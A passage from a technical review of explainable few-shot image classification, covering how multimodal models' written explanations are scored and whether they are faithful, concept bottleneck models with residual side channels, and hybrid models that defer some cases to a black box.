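Qwen's axioms also had almost no content. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored 1.06 for covering what was in the image and 1.09 for precise detail, but 5.00 for conciseness. The prompt illustrated the notation with placeholders such as F1 and F2, and the model may have copied these instead of filling in visible features. If so, the drop reflects trouble with an unfamiliar format more than the difficulty of explaining. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues similarly suggest that developers haven't trained these models to write formal logic while classifying.

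The plain-language condition is a better test of whether explaining reduces accuracy, and there the models classified two fewer images correctly out of 1,152. They classified eight fewer correctly with feature lists and 17 fewer with if-then rules. Changes this small can come from the wording of a prompt. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), adding an instruction that began by noting that the options were fine-grained raised accuracy on dog breeds from 46.2% to 48.3% and lowered it on food from 67.1% to 65.4%. It also made the model less reliable at following the required answer format.

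An experiment could separate the two causes by requiring equally rigid output without reasons, such as a formal list of the images in the prompt. If accuracy fell just as much, the format would be responsible.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 3.2 points on textures, the smallest drop, compared with 3.5 on flowers, 3.8 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on pets. Yet they also write that accuracy fell most on textures, and explain this by saying that textures are harder to put into formal terms.

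### Nine scores for an explanation

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had another language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, rate each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. This judge received the query image, the possible classes, the model's full output and a scoring guide, but not the support images. The last column of the table shows how closely its ranking of explanations matched the human raters' ranking, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

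| Criterion | What a high score means | Plain language | Feature list | If-then rules | Logic axioms | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual groundedness | Covers everything relevant in the image | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.31 | 0.74 |
| Hallucination-free | Mentions only what is visible | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 | 0.38 |
| Concept counting | Gives correct numbers, for example of petals | 4.68 | 4.68 | 4.37 | 4.20 | 0.23 |
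| Comprehensibility | Is easy to read | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | Has nothing superfluous | 4.81 | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.94 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | Uses precise details | 3.73 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 2.85 | 0.61 |
| Local discriminativeness | Names features that separate the class from the others in the episode | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.10 | 0.66 |
| Instruction following | Keeps to the required format | 4.70 | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.05 | 0.73 |
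| Logical coherence | Forms a valid argument | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 2.97 | 0.62 |

If-then rules scored highest for coverage, specificity and discriminativeness, while feature lists scored highest for avoiding hallucinations. Logic axioms were worst on every criterion except conciseness. They still scored fairly high for avoiding hallucinations, but they mentioned hardly anything visible and so had few chances to hallucinate.

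For the human check, three researchers rated 192 of the 4,608 explanations, three for every combination of condition, model and dataset, with two researchers rating each explanation. The match was above 0.6 on six of the nine criteria. It was only 0.38 for hallucinations, which Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute to most scores being close to 5, leaving little to rank. Even so, the judge's scores are poorly validated on whether the explanation is true of the picture.

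The raters' screen also showed the predicted class in green if it was correct and in red if it was wrong. People may rate an explanation lower when they know the answer is wrong. The judge wasn't told which answers were correct, but it could recognise many of the classes. Some of the agreement between the raters and the judge may therefore come from both reacting to whether the prediction was correct rather than to the explanation.

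### Good explanations and correct answers

Answers were more often correct when the explanation named distinguishing features. The correlation between local discriminativeness and correctness was 0.30 to 0.35 in the first three explanation conditions and 0.21 with logic axioms. Logical coherence correlated with correctness at 0.36 in the plain-language condition but only 0.04 with axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that a model that has found the distinguishing evidence can both classify the image and put the reason into words.

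The correlation would also exist if the model made up every explanation after deciding. Suppose the query shows a Siamese cat and the model answers "Persian". If the explanation mentions the cat's short coat, it doesn't support the answer, and if it mentions a long coat, it doesn't match the image. A judge that knows the breeds has a reason to lower the score in both cases. If the model answers "Siamese", any accurate description of the breed fits both the image and the label, so the explanation gets a good score regardless of how the model reached its answer.

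Clear photographs have the same effect, since they are easier both to classify and to describe. A high score is therefore evidence that an explanation fits the image and the label, but it does not show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the decision. Testing faithfulness requires changing something, for example editing the cat's eye colour in the photograph, or altering the written reasons and letting the model continue to the class name, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues did neither.

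The scores can also fail to reflect false reasons for correct answers. In preliminary experiments, a model named a flower species correctly but gave the wrong number of petals.

### Does the model need the labelled images?

A model may cite the labelled examples in its explanation even when it recognised the class from pretraining. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues told the models in their prompts not to use outside knowledge, but nothing enforced this. Accuracy was 7 points higher with five images per class than with one, so the examples helped. But the prompts always included the real class names, and no condition left out the examples, so the results don't show how much the models already knew.

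Islam (2026), in *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, separated the information in class names from the information in example images. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, images cropped to a single object and used three versions of the prompt. The first included the class names and five example images per class, the second included only the names, and the third included the examples grouped by class but without the class names.

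| Objects | Names and examples | Names only | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gulls and terns | 81.1% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Cat breeds | 98.3% | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Aircraft | 96.1% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| Ships in satellite images | 46.7% | 40.8% | 40.6% |
| Cell lines | 45.6% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

On the first four sets, each with ten similar classes, the model did nearly as well with only the class names or only the example images as with both. It could recognise the classes by name and also match images without identifying what they showed. When the prompt contains both names and examples, we can't tell from accuracy which the model used, so an explanation that cites the examples could be wrong without any loss of accuracy.

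On the cell lines, by contrast, accuracy was close to chance when the model had only the names. Adding the examples raised it by 30 points, so the model must have used them there, but it still got more than half of the decisions wrong. The high accuracies on cars and cats are therefore a poor guide to how the model would do on classes that are new to it.

Smaller models depend more on the class names. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 VL 8B. On six standard datasets, most of the models were nearly perfect without any examples, and often did better than with one example per class. Replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2" lowered accuracy, even on these familiar datasets. Hiding the names barely affected Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps because it is a stronger model, or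 because it had five examples per class instead of one.

Wang and colleagues got better results by splitting each episode into pairs. For every support image, the program asks the model whether that image and the query show the same class, and reads off the model's score for answering "yes". The class with the highest average wins:

score of class n = (1/K) · Σ yes-score(support image k of class n, query), summed over its K support images

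This raised accuracy with and without class names, on the standard datasets and on six less familiar ones such as Lego bricks and Egyptian hieroglyphs. It also makes the decision easier to inspect, because a person can see which labelled images the model scored as most similar to the query. The scores don't show which properties made the images similar.

### What happens inside the model

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, examined the internal computation behind such decisions. They used Ministral 3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and gave it three classes per episode under the meaningless names Rud, Baz and Gip, so it couldn't recognise a class by its name. With one image per class, its accuracy was 34.4%, about the same as guessing. It rose to 77.2% with two images, 82.4% with three and 85.4% with five.

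At each position in the prompt, the model's internal state is a list of 3,072 numbers. de Senneville and colleagues took the state just before the class name and used about 32,000 practice episodes to find directions in this space that bring images of the same class together. Roughly ten directions were enough. A program that compared each query with the class prototypes using only these directions got about 90% of queries right, more than the model itself did with the same three images per class.

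This comparison could still be something that researchers can do with the model's internal states and that the model doesn't do itself. To find out, de Senneville and colleagues removed the 15 most important directions from the internal states h:

h′ = h − V · Vᵀ · h

With three images per class, removing the 15 directions that form the columns of the matrix V lowered accuracy by 12.9 points. Removing 128 random directions lowered it by only 1.9 points, and doubling the strength of the 15 directions raised it by 3.9. The decision therefore depends on these directions, but the model was still right about 70% of the time without them, so it must also be able to use other information.

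These directions have no names, and the way they arrange images depends on the other images in the prompt. Someone who worked out what a direction meant in one episode might have to start again in the next. The results show that part of the decision passes through unnamed features, as in any other black box. An explanation that mentioned blue eyes would need separate evidence to connect it to those features. The model wrote no explanations in this experiment, so the results don't show that an explanation would have been false.

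*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) compares models' written reasoning with the parts of the image they attended to. In some failures, the model paid almost no attention to the region that contained the relevant difference. In others, it wrote a plausible explanation that conflicted with the visual evidence it attended to. Attention is an imperfect guide to what influences an output, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the model's internal state. They still suggest that a model can write a convincing description while making little use of what it describes.

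### Moving the words ahead of the decision

The logic axioms of Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues resemble a concept-based classifier in that they list features and rules that lead from those features to a class, but no program applies the rules. The model writes the rules and then the class name, which need not follow from them. The coherence score was only 2.97 out of 5, so many of the arguments would probably have failed if a program had checked them.

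If a program derived the class from the written features and rules, those would determine the decision, as in a concept bottleneck. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues propose using the axioms as input to a second classifier in future work. However, because the model is given the possible classes before it lists the features, it could still recognise a Siamese cat first and then list whatever features lead to "Siamese". Asking about each feature separately, without mentioning the classes, would make this harder.

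Another option is to replace the example images in the prompt with written instructions, which *Instruction Distillation* (2026) tests with two multimodal models on seven fine-grained datasets. Accuracy improved, and the prompts became shorter. Five example images had made a prompt almost six times as expensive as one without any. A person can read and edit all the class information in the written prompt. However, the model still classifies the query image by unnamed features, and may recognise the class without following the instructions.

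## What does adding a black-box channel to every decision gain and cost?

The reasons that a multimodal model writes may have no influence on its decision. In a concept bottleneck, the concepts do determine the decision, but any information they leave out is lost. Some designs therefore use the concepts together with a second set of numbers that have no agreed human meaning. These numbers, often called a residual, reach the decision through a side channel that bypasses the concepts.

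Debot and Marra write all such models in one form. One network computes concept values c from the image x, another computes a vector z, and a third function predicts the class y from both:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z), summed over all values of c and z

Most designs compute a single c and a single z for each image, so the formula reduces to p(y | c, z). *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) treats the ordinary concept bottleneck as the special case where z has size zero. At the other extreme, the third function does not use c, and the model is a black box that also outputs a list of concepts.

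A side channel can supply information missing from the concepts or compensate for wrong concept values. It can also help when the concepts are complete and correct but the rule is too simple. No linear rule can compute exclusive-or from two concepts, but Debot and Marra point out that a channel with two extra numbers solves the problem. One number is 1 when only the first concept is present, the other is 1 when only the second is, and the linear rule adds them. Higher accuracy with a channel therefore does not prove that the concept list was incomplete.

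Most studies of side channels use full training sets, with about 25 images per class for birds and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The main results for the four designs below date from 2022 to 2024, and none comes from N-way K-shot episodes. They show how a channel performs with enough training data, which a novel class doesn't provide.

### Correcting a concept classifier afterwards

The hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced, starts from a finished black-box network that turns each image into an embedding f(x). To represent a concept such as "stripes", a program takes 50 images with stripes and 50 without, and finds a linear boundary between their embeddings. The direction v perpendicular to this boundary stands for the concept. With CLIP, the embedding of the word "stripes" can take its place, so nobody has to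 collect examples. The concept value measures how far the image's embedding extends in that direction:

cᵢ = f(x) · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²

A sparse linear classifier g learns to predict the class from these values. Its weights then stay fixed while a second linear classifier r, the residual, learns from the whole embedding to correct what g gets wrong:

class scores = g(c) + r(f(x))

| Dataset and concepts | Concepts only | With residual | Black box |
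|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 170 concepts learned from images | 77.7% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 206 phrases with CLIP | 83.3% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 170 concepts learned from images | 52.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 527 phrases with CLIP | 60.0% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| CUB, 112 attributes | 58.8% | 61.0% | 61.2% |

The residual closed most of the gap in every row, and it added less when the concepts were better. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 everyday classes, it added 16 points with the general-purpose concepts and 9 with phrases. On birds, the gap was small even without the residual. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained an ordinary concept bottleneck on the same bird network, using attribute labels for every training photograph. It reached 62.9% without a residual, slightly more than the black box.

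The recovery is less impressive than it looks, because r can turn the hybrid into any linear classifier on the embedding. Both g and r are linear functions of that embedding, and the hybrid adds them together. On the CIFAR datasets, the black box is also a linear classifier on the same embedding, so the hybrid could copy it exactly by setting r to the black box's scores minus g's, whatever the concepts were. Only a mild penalty on large weights in r ties the final decision to the concepts.

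We can therefore infer little about the concepts in such a model from its high accuracy. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses experiments with randomly generated concept directions to argue that accuracy can be misleading even without a residual.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that, on both CIFAR datasets, the residual changed the answer mostly when the concept classifier had low confidence, and they report that these changes corrected mistakes. They acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) later tested the hybrid on several datasets and found only a minor improvement in predictive performance over the version without a residual.

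### When the residual reverses the decision

Suppose a hybrid classifier has to decide whether a photograph shows a robin or a finch. In this invented example, two concepts contribute to each score:

| Contribution | Robin | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Orange breast | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Grey back | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Concept score | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Residual | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Final score | 1.7 | 2.2 |

From the concepts alone, the classifier would predict "robin" with a probability of 62%. With the residual added, it predicts "finch" with the same probability. The concept part of the explanation stays the same because the residual changes neither the concept values nor their weights. A person who reads that part finds reasons for "robin" next to the prediction "finch". Displaying the residual as well would show that unnamed features determined the prediction, but not what those features were.

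A reader can see the problem here because the answer contradicts the concepts. If the residuals were +3.0 for the robin and 0 for the finch, the answer would agree with the concepts, but six sevenths of the margin would come from unnamed features. Finding such cases requires comparing decisions with and without the channel.

Even the sizes of the concept contributions are partly arbitrary. Let C be the matrix whose rows turn the embedding f into concept values, v the concept weights for a class, and w its residual weights. For any list of numbers u,

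v · (C·f) + w · f = (v + u) · (C·f) + (w − Cᵀ·u) · f

Different concept weights can give a photograph the same score if the residual offsets the difference. In the example, the orange breast could contribute 2.5 to the robin's score instead of 1.5, with a residual of −1.4 instead of −0.4, and the total would still be 1.7. We therefore can't tell from the decisions alone how much the orange breast matters. The training procedure determines how the score is split between the concepts and the residual, and fitting the concepts first gives them credit for everything they can predict.

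*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a version that joins the concept values and the embedding into one list and applies a single linear classifier to it. If all the weights train together, nothing gives the concepts priority. According to the paper, keeping the original accuracy this way reduces faithfulness to the bottleneck.

The residual can also make a classifier harder to correct. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on misleading photographs, for example with a dog in every picture of a table, and tested them on tables without dogs. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy by 9.3 points without a residual and by 5.8 with one. They suggest that the residual still contains information about the dog. In a second experiment, 30 people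 chose which concepts to remove, and accuracy rose by 9.9 points without a residual and 9.4 with one, so it is uncertain how much the residual hinders correction.

### Feeding concepts and features to a neural network

In the hybrid, a person can at least separate the residual's contribution from that of the concepts. The concept residual model, which Debot and Marra credit to a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues, gives this up. One network computes the concepts, another computes z, and a third, h, combines them:

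p(y | x) = h(c(x), z(x))

Because h can combine any concept with any unnamed number, an orange breast might count in favour of a robin in one photograph and against it in another, depending on z. This model can represent much more complicated rules than the hybrid, but it has no fixed concept weights for a person to read.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler related model that replaces h with a single linear layer. For birds, the layer received 112 concept values and 1,680 unnamed numbers. Correcting the concept values by hand had little effect on this model's accuracy, and the paper proposed a different design.

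### Two vectors for each concept

The concept embedding model has no separate block of unnamed numbers. For each concept i, it computes two vectors from the image, one for the concept being present (eᵢ⁺) and one for its being absent (eᵢ⁻). It also predicts the probability pᵢ that the concept is present and uses it to mix the two:

eᵢ = pᵢ · eᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) · eᵢ⁻

A linear layer then predicts the class from the mixed vectors of all concepts. Each vector has 16 numbers in the bird model. During training, the program replaces pᵢ with the concept's true label a quarter of the time, so the model learns to respond when a person corrects a concept.

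The results below are averages over five training runs. All the models were trained on full training sets. The black box had the same architecture as the model with unnamed numbers but was trained without concept labels.

| Task | Concepts only | With unnamed numbers | Concept embeddings | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Directions of two arrows | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
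| Faces (CelebA) | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Birds (CUB) | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 73.4% |

The first two tasks use artificial data. In the exclusive-or task, the concepts are complete, and the only obstacle is that the decision rule is linear. The second task is to decide whether two arrows point in roughly the same direction, but the concepts record only how each arrow compares with a reference direction. The face task has 256 classes, one for each combination of eight yes-or-no attributes. Only six of those attributes serve as concepts, so knowing all six perfectly still leaves four possible classes.

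Both kinds of channel helped greatly on the artificial tasks and by about 5 points on faces. The unnamed numbers brought no measurable benefit on birds, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard the 112 attributes as a complete description. That model's 95% interval ran from 64.3% to 77.7%, so its apparent loss may be due to chance. Concept embeddings beat the black box by 3.7 points, but they also learned from attribute labels, which Tokmakov and colleagues had found can improve black-box features too.

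Researchers disagree about whether concept embeddings contain a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all information flows through the concepts, because training ties each pair of vectors to a concept label. Debot and Marra count the vectors as the side channel. For example, "black forehead" might have a probability of 0.9 in two photographs. In one, the vectors are (2, 1) for present and (−1, 0) for absent, which mix to (1.7, 0.9). In the other, they are (0, 3) and (−1, 0), which mix to (−0.1, 2.7). A person sees the same probability both times, but the linear layer receives very different numbers.

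Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments support Debot and Marra's view. Their vectors for "white wings" lay close together for photographs of the same species, so the vectors contained more than the colour of the wings. They also trained a model on 28 of the 112 bird attributes, and a simple classifier could then predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the vectors are interpretable. It also means that vectors named after 28 attributes carried information about 84 others, although some of that follows from correlations between attributes.

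### Turning the residual into named concepts

The method from Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses a side channel only during training. It starts with a list of words, whose CLIP embeddings form the rows of a matrix W, and adds a few random vectors as the rows of a matrix U:

class scores = g(W · f(x)) + r(U · f(x))

For each batch of images, the program first updates g using only the words. It then holds g fixed and updates r and U, so that the extra vectors learn what the words miss.

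The next stage replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. The program removes one and adds a new vector, starting near the average of the existing word embeddings. Training adjusts the new vector to improve the concept classifier's accuracy, with an extra penalty:

L_sim = 1 − (average similarity to the five closest words in a large candidate list)

The penalty pulls the vector towards words that people know. When no unnamed vectors remain, the side channel is gone.

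| Data | Original words | With discovered concepts | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six datasets | 58.1% | 70.1% | 77.1% |
| CUB | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% |

On CIFAR-10, adding ten concepts to the existing 237 brought accuracy to 88.0%, compared with 88.6% for the black box. On CIFAR-100, adding 15 to the existing 372 brought it to 67.9%, compared with 70.0%. When Shang and colleagues ran Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid on the same features, it reached 87.6% and 66.8%. A residual that is turned into named concepts can therefore recover about as much accuracy as a permanent one, at least for everyday objects.

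It worked much less well for birds, where it recovered 2.6 points of a gap of more than 12. The candidate words are nouns and adjectives from descriptions of ordinary scenes, and few distinguish one sparrow from another. A concept bottleneck trained on CUB's own attribute labels reached 65.1%. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that finding words for such fine distinctions remains a challenge.

The discovered names also need checking. One was "nectar", which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies. Nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the vector may respond to the flower a bee is sitting on. Shang and colleagues track how similar each finished vector is to its closest words, which implies that a vector may not exactly match its word.

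Shang and colleagues class the hybrid post-hoc model as not interpretable, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues call it less interpretable but more powerful. Debot and Marra consider the decision rule interpretable but not the residual, since the rule adds the residual score to a readable concept score. All three descriptions fit the robin example, because a reader can check the addition but can't tell why the finch gained 0.6.

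### Side channels since 2025

Concept-only models are still less accurate than black boxes, and a black-box channel could close that gap. With full training sets, Du and colleagues' flexible concept bottleneck used about 29 concepts on average and reached 63.5% on birds and 66.3% on ImageNet, compared with 71.0% and 73.1% for black boxes on the same network. When Du and colleagues limited the black box to about 30 of its own features, its accuracy dropped to 53.3% and 57.0%. Much of the gap may therefore come from keeping the explanation short rather than from using named concepts. A channel that carries the whole embedding removes both the limit on the number of features and the requirement that they be named concepts.

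Debot and Marra's 2025 framework also covers designs in which z chooses a rule instead of adding features. In their concept memory reasoner, z selects one rule from a learned list of rules that use only concepts. In the deep concept reasoner, z builds a new rule for each image by setting which concepts matter and whether each should be present or absent. A person can read the whole rule and check it against the photograph. But unnamed features determine which rule applies, so a network that had already recognised a finch could select whichever rule leads to "finch". Debot and Marra also propose a training penalty for relying on the channel, which works for all these designs.

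Others do without the channel. The method in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a trained network, names them with multimodal language models, and rebuilds each image's embedding from a small number of them:

f(x) ≈ Σ aᵢ · vᵢ, with most of the aᵢ equal to zero

A linear classifier receives only the rebuilt embedding, without the difference between f(x) and that embedding, which a residual could have used. Residual designs also continue to appear, for example in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

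### Adding image features to generated phrases

VRL, the method that turns a multimodal model's answers about an image into zeros and ones, provides more direct evidence on small training sets. Yang, Yin and colleagues added CLIP's unnamed image features to these answers. Each of the five iNaturalist families again had ten training images per species:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers about features shared within a species | 58.3% |
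| CLIP image features | 63.3% |
| Answers about differences between species | 65.3% |
| Both kinds of answers | 67.9% |
| Both kinds of answers and CLIP features, one classifier | 73.9% |
| Both kinds of answers and CLIP features, three classifiers | 76.5% |

For the 73.9% result, the program joined all the numbers into one list and trained a single classifier on it. For the best result, it trained a separate classifier on each of the three inputs and averaged their probabilities:

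p(y | x) = [p_differences(y | x) + p_shared(y | x) + p_CLIP(y | x)] / 3

The average shows how much of the final probability came from CLIP's unnamed features. The two classifiers for the answers used logistic regression, and the one for CLIP features was a small neural network. Yang, Yin and colleagues tried six such combinations, with accuracies from 67.1% to 76.5%. The least accurate used logistic regression for all three inputs and did slightly worse than the answers alone. There were about 260 test photographs, so the gain from 67.9% to 73.9% means about 16 more photographs classified correctly, and the gain from 67.9% to 76.5% means about 22 more. The second gain is probably inflated because it comes from picking the best of six combinations.

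Combining CLIP's features with the phrases can raise accuracy even when both contain the same information, because the two sources make different mistakes. If LLaVA gives a wrong answer about a seed head in one photograph, CLIP's features may still point to the right species. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that CLIP's features contain visual details that the phrases leave out, although they may.

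Another result from the same tests suggests that the phrases may leave out little of what CLIP's features contain. When CLIP itself scored the phrases, its accuracy was 60.6%, 2.7 points below its accuracy with unnamed features. Both figures come from the same network, so this gap is a cleaner estimate of the accuracy lost by using phrases, but it amounts to only about seven photographs.

A direct test would be to ask a second multimodal model the same questions and add its answers instead of CLIP's features. If accuracy rose about as much as it did with CLIP's features, unreliable answers would be the main problem. If it rose much less, the phrases would be missing something that CLIP's features contain. More phrases might then recover part of what is missing, since adding the answers about shared features to the answers about differences had already gained 2.7 points.

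### Learning a residual from one image

The residual of Yuksekgonul and colleagues has separate weights for each class, so weights learned for 200 known species are of no use for a new one. With 768-dimensional CLIP embeddings, learning the weights for five new species from a 1-shot support set means fitting 3,840 numbers to five photographs.

Training on so few images has a predictable effect. If the residual weights start at zero, the first training step sets the weights for class k to

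wₖ = η · Σ (1[yᵢ = k] − pₖ(xᵢ)) · f(xᵢ), summed over the support images

Here η is the step size, pₖ(xᵢ) is the probability that the concept classifier gives to class k, and 1[yᵢ = k] is 1 if image i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. The weights are a combination of the support images' embeddings, so the residual has become a simple black-box few-shot classifier that compares the query with those images in the unnamed feature space.

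The residual classifier's influence depends on the concept classifier's errors on the support images. If the concept classifier gives a support photograph of a robin a 60% probability of being a robin, that photograph contributes to the residual classifier's robin weights with a factor of 0.40. At 95%, the factor is only 0.05. But a linear classifier with hundreds of concepts can usually fit five photographs almost perfectly, even if it does badly on new ones. The residual classifier then has almost nothing to correct during training, so it stays weak even on query images that the concept classifier gets wrong.

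Learning the channel from base classes avoids this problem. A network learns to compute z on the base classes, stays fixed, and supplies a second prototype for each novel class. If Cₖ and Zₖ are the averages of the support images' concept values and z vectors, the score is

score of class k = −d(c(x), Cₖ) − λ · d(z(x), Zₖ)

The number λ sets the channel's strength, and developers can choose it on the validation classes. Adding a species still requires only computing averages. COMET's whole-image distance works this way, with λ = 1. The drawback is that z contains whatever helped separate the base classes, which can include the background, as it did in COMET.

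In the model of Ji and colleagues, the uninterpreted second list of numbers also comes from a network trained on base classes. On birds, it helped more with one support image per class than with five. This fits the idea that unnamed features help most when the concept averages are noisy, but it is weak evidence because the model's 1-shot results are unstable.

A system can also take z from a pretrained network such as CLIP instead of training its own black-box channel. VRL does this and trains only its final classifier on the labelled images. In a 1-shot episode, averaging the CLIP embeddings would avoid training the classifier too.

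The extra vectors in Shang and colleagues' approach represent concepts that all classes share, so another possibility is for a program to discover the missing concepts on the base classes, name them, and use them in the prototypes of novel classes, so that every feature in the decision has a name. Their test with few images doesn't settle whether this would work, because it varied the number of labelled images per class, from one upwards, instead of moving from base classes to novel ones. On everyday objects, the method was more accurate than a linear classifier on CLIP features with one to eight images per class. On finer distinctions, it was more accurate only when images were very scarce, and the linear classifier did better as their number grew, especially on flowers and birds. The method also uses the class names to set the starting weights of each discovered concept, an advantage that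 the linear classifier lacked.

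## When should a system fall back to a black box, and does the switch choose well?

A side channel influences every decision, including those that the concepts would have got right without it. In a hybrid interpretable model, by contrast, an interpretable part decides the cases it can handle and a black box decides the rest, with a gate assigning each case to one or the other. The model's transparency is the share of cases that the interpretable part decides, from 0% for an ordinary black box to 100% for a fully interpretable model.

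### Rules that also act as the gate

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) proposed this measure and a model in which short rules select cases and decide them. On heart-disease records, one rule predicts disease for patients under 35 whose maximum heart rate is at least 178. Another predicts no disease for patients over 40 unless their chest pain is type 4. Patients who match no rule go to the black box. Wang compares this to a hospital where a resident or nurse handles textbook cases and calls in experienced doctors for irregular ones.

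The black box is already complete when the search for rules begins, and the program needs only its predictions. It adds or removes one rule at a time to minimise

error rate of the whole system + θ₁ · number of rules − θ₂ · transparency

The constant θ₁ keeps the list of rules short, and θ₂ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for transparency. If θ₂ is 0.05, a change that raises transparency by 20 points is worth making as long as it raises the error rate by less than one point and adds no rules.

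In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) generalised the method so that a linear model can replace the rules. They also plotted accuracy against transparency, which shows developers how much accuracy they lose as the share of interpretable decisions grows. Both papers used structured records and text, not images.

In practice, Wang's method gave developers little control over transparency. When Ferry and colleagues reran it on income data with 20 values of the transparency weight, transparency jumped from 0 to about 50% around a single value, and runs with identical settings gave different results. Their own method lets the developer set a minimum transparency, then finds the best list of rules that reaches it on the training data.

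### Which part should learn first?

Wang's method first trains the black box and then fits rules around it. Because the black box's predictions are already available, the method can choose rules that correct some of the mistakes. Ferry and colleagues also tried the reverse order. Their program finds rules for the easy cases first, then trains the black box with extra weight on the cases that no rule covers. Each uncovered case counts e^α times as much as a covered one, or about 2.7 times for α = 1. The covered cases stay in the training data so that the black box doesn't overfit when few uncovered cases remain.

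This lets the black box specialise, and in one experiment the weighting improved its accuracy on the uncovered cases by 2.3 points. But the rules can't correct the black box's mistakes, because the program settles how to divide the cases before it trains the black box.

The main theoretical result of Ferry and colleagues is a limit on the probability that a hybrid's true error rate exceeds ε. It applies if the hybrid fits M training examples perfectly and the division of cases is known in advance:

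P(error > ε) ≤ |H_c| · (C + (1 − C) · exp(−ε))^M + |H_s| · (1 − C + C · exp(−ε))^M + small terms

C is the transparency, and |H_c| and |H_s| are the numbers of functions that the black box and the interpretable part can represent. The omitted terms matter only when C is close to 0 or 1. Raising C decreases the second term and increases the first, because the black box has fewer examples to learn from. The limit is therefore lowest at an intermediate transparency, which Ferry and colleagues call a sweet spot. This point moves towards the black box if the black box is more complex, and towards the interpretable part if there are more training data.

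A hybrid might therefore be more accurate than either part alone. But the result assumes that some hybrid makes no errors, and the limit is loose. Ferry and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the best transparency in a real application.

The tests used three sets of records about people, with between 6,150 and 203,358 entries. On income and employment data, hybrids with about 70% transparency were as accurate as the black box alone. One employment model decided 73% of cases with four short rules based on factors such as age, disability and position in the household. On the COMPAS data about repeat offending, a hybrid with three rules and 43% transparency was more accurate than the black box alone, as the theory allows.

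These hybrids apply rules to recorded facts, such as a person's age. In few-shot recognition, a rule about a bird would instead use attributes that a network predicted, which may be wrong. The hybrids also need thousands of labelled examples to establish where simple rules are good enough. A support set of five photographs is too small for that, so a few-shot gate has to learn from the base classes.

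### When is it worth deferring?

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, give the condition in a particularly clear form. A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each case ends up in one of its leaves. The tree either assigns the leaf's most common class or defers to the black box. It should defer for leaf A if

errors of the black box in A + λ · number of cases in A < errors of the tree in A

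where λ is the price of an unexplained decision. Suppose a leaf contains 100 training cases, of which the tree gets 30 wrong and the black box 12. At λ = 0.1, deferring costs 12 + 10 = 22, so the tree defers. If the black box got 25 wrong, deferring would cost 35 and the tree would keep the leaf, even though it makes just as many mistakes there as before. So a high error rate in the interpretable part is not enough to justify deferring. The black box also has to do better on the same cases.

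Schwartz and colleagues compared a simple method, which grows an ordinary tree and then marks some leaves for deferral, with two methods that consider deferral while building the tree. Over 15 real datasets, the average error rates were within 0.6 points of one another. On several small datasets the gaps were larger, up to 10.9 points, but they didn't consistently favour any method. Schwartz and colleagues explain the similar averages with a limit on how far the simple method's trade-off between error and deferral can fall short of the best possible tree's:

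⅛ · (1 + 2ε)² + δ + α

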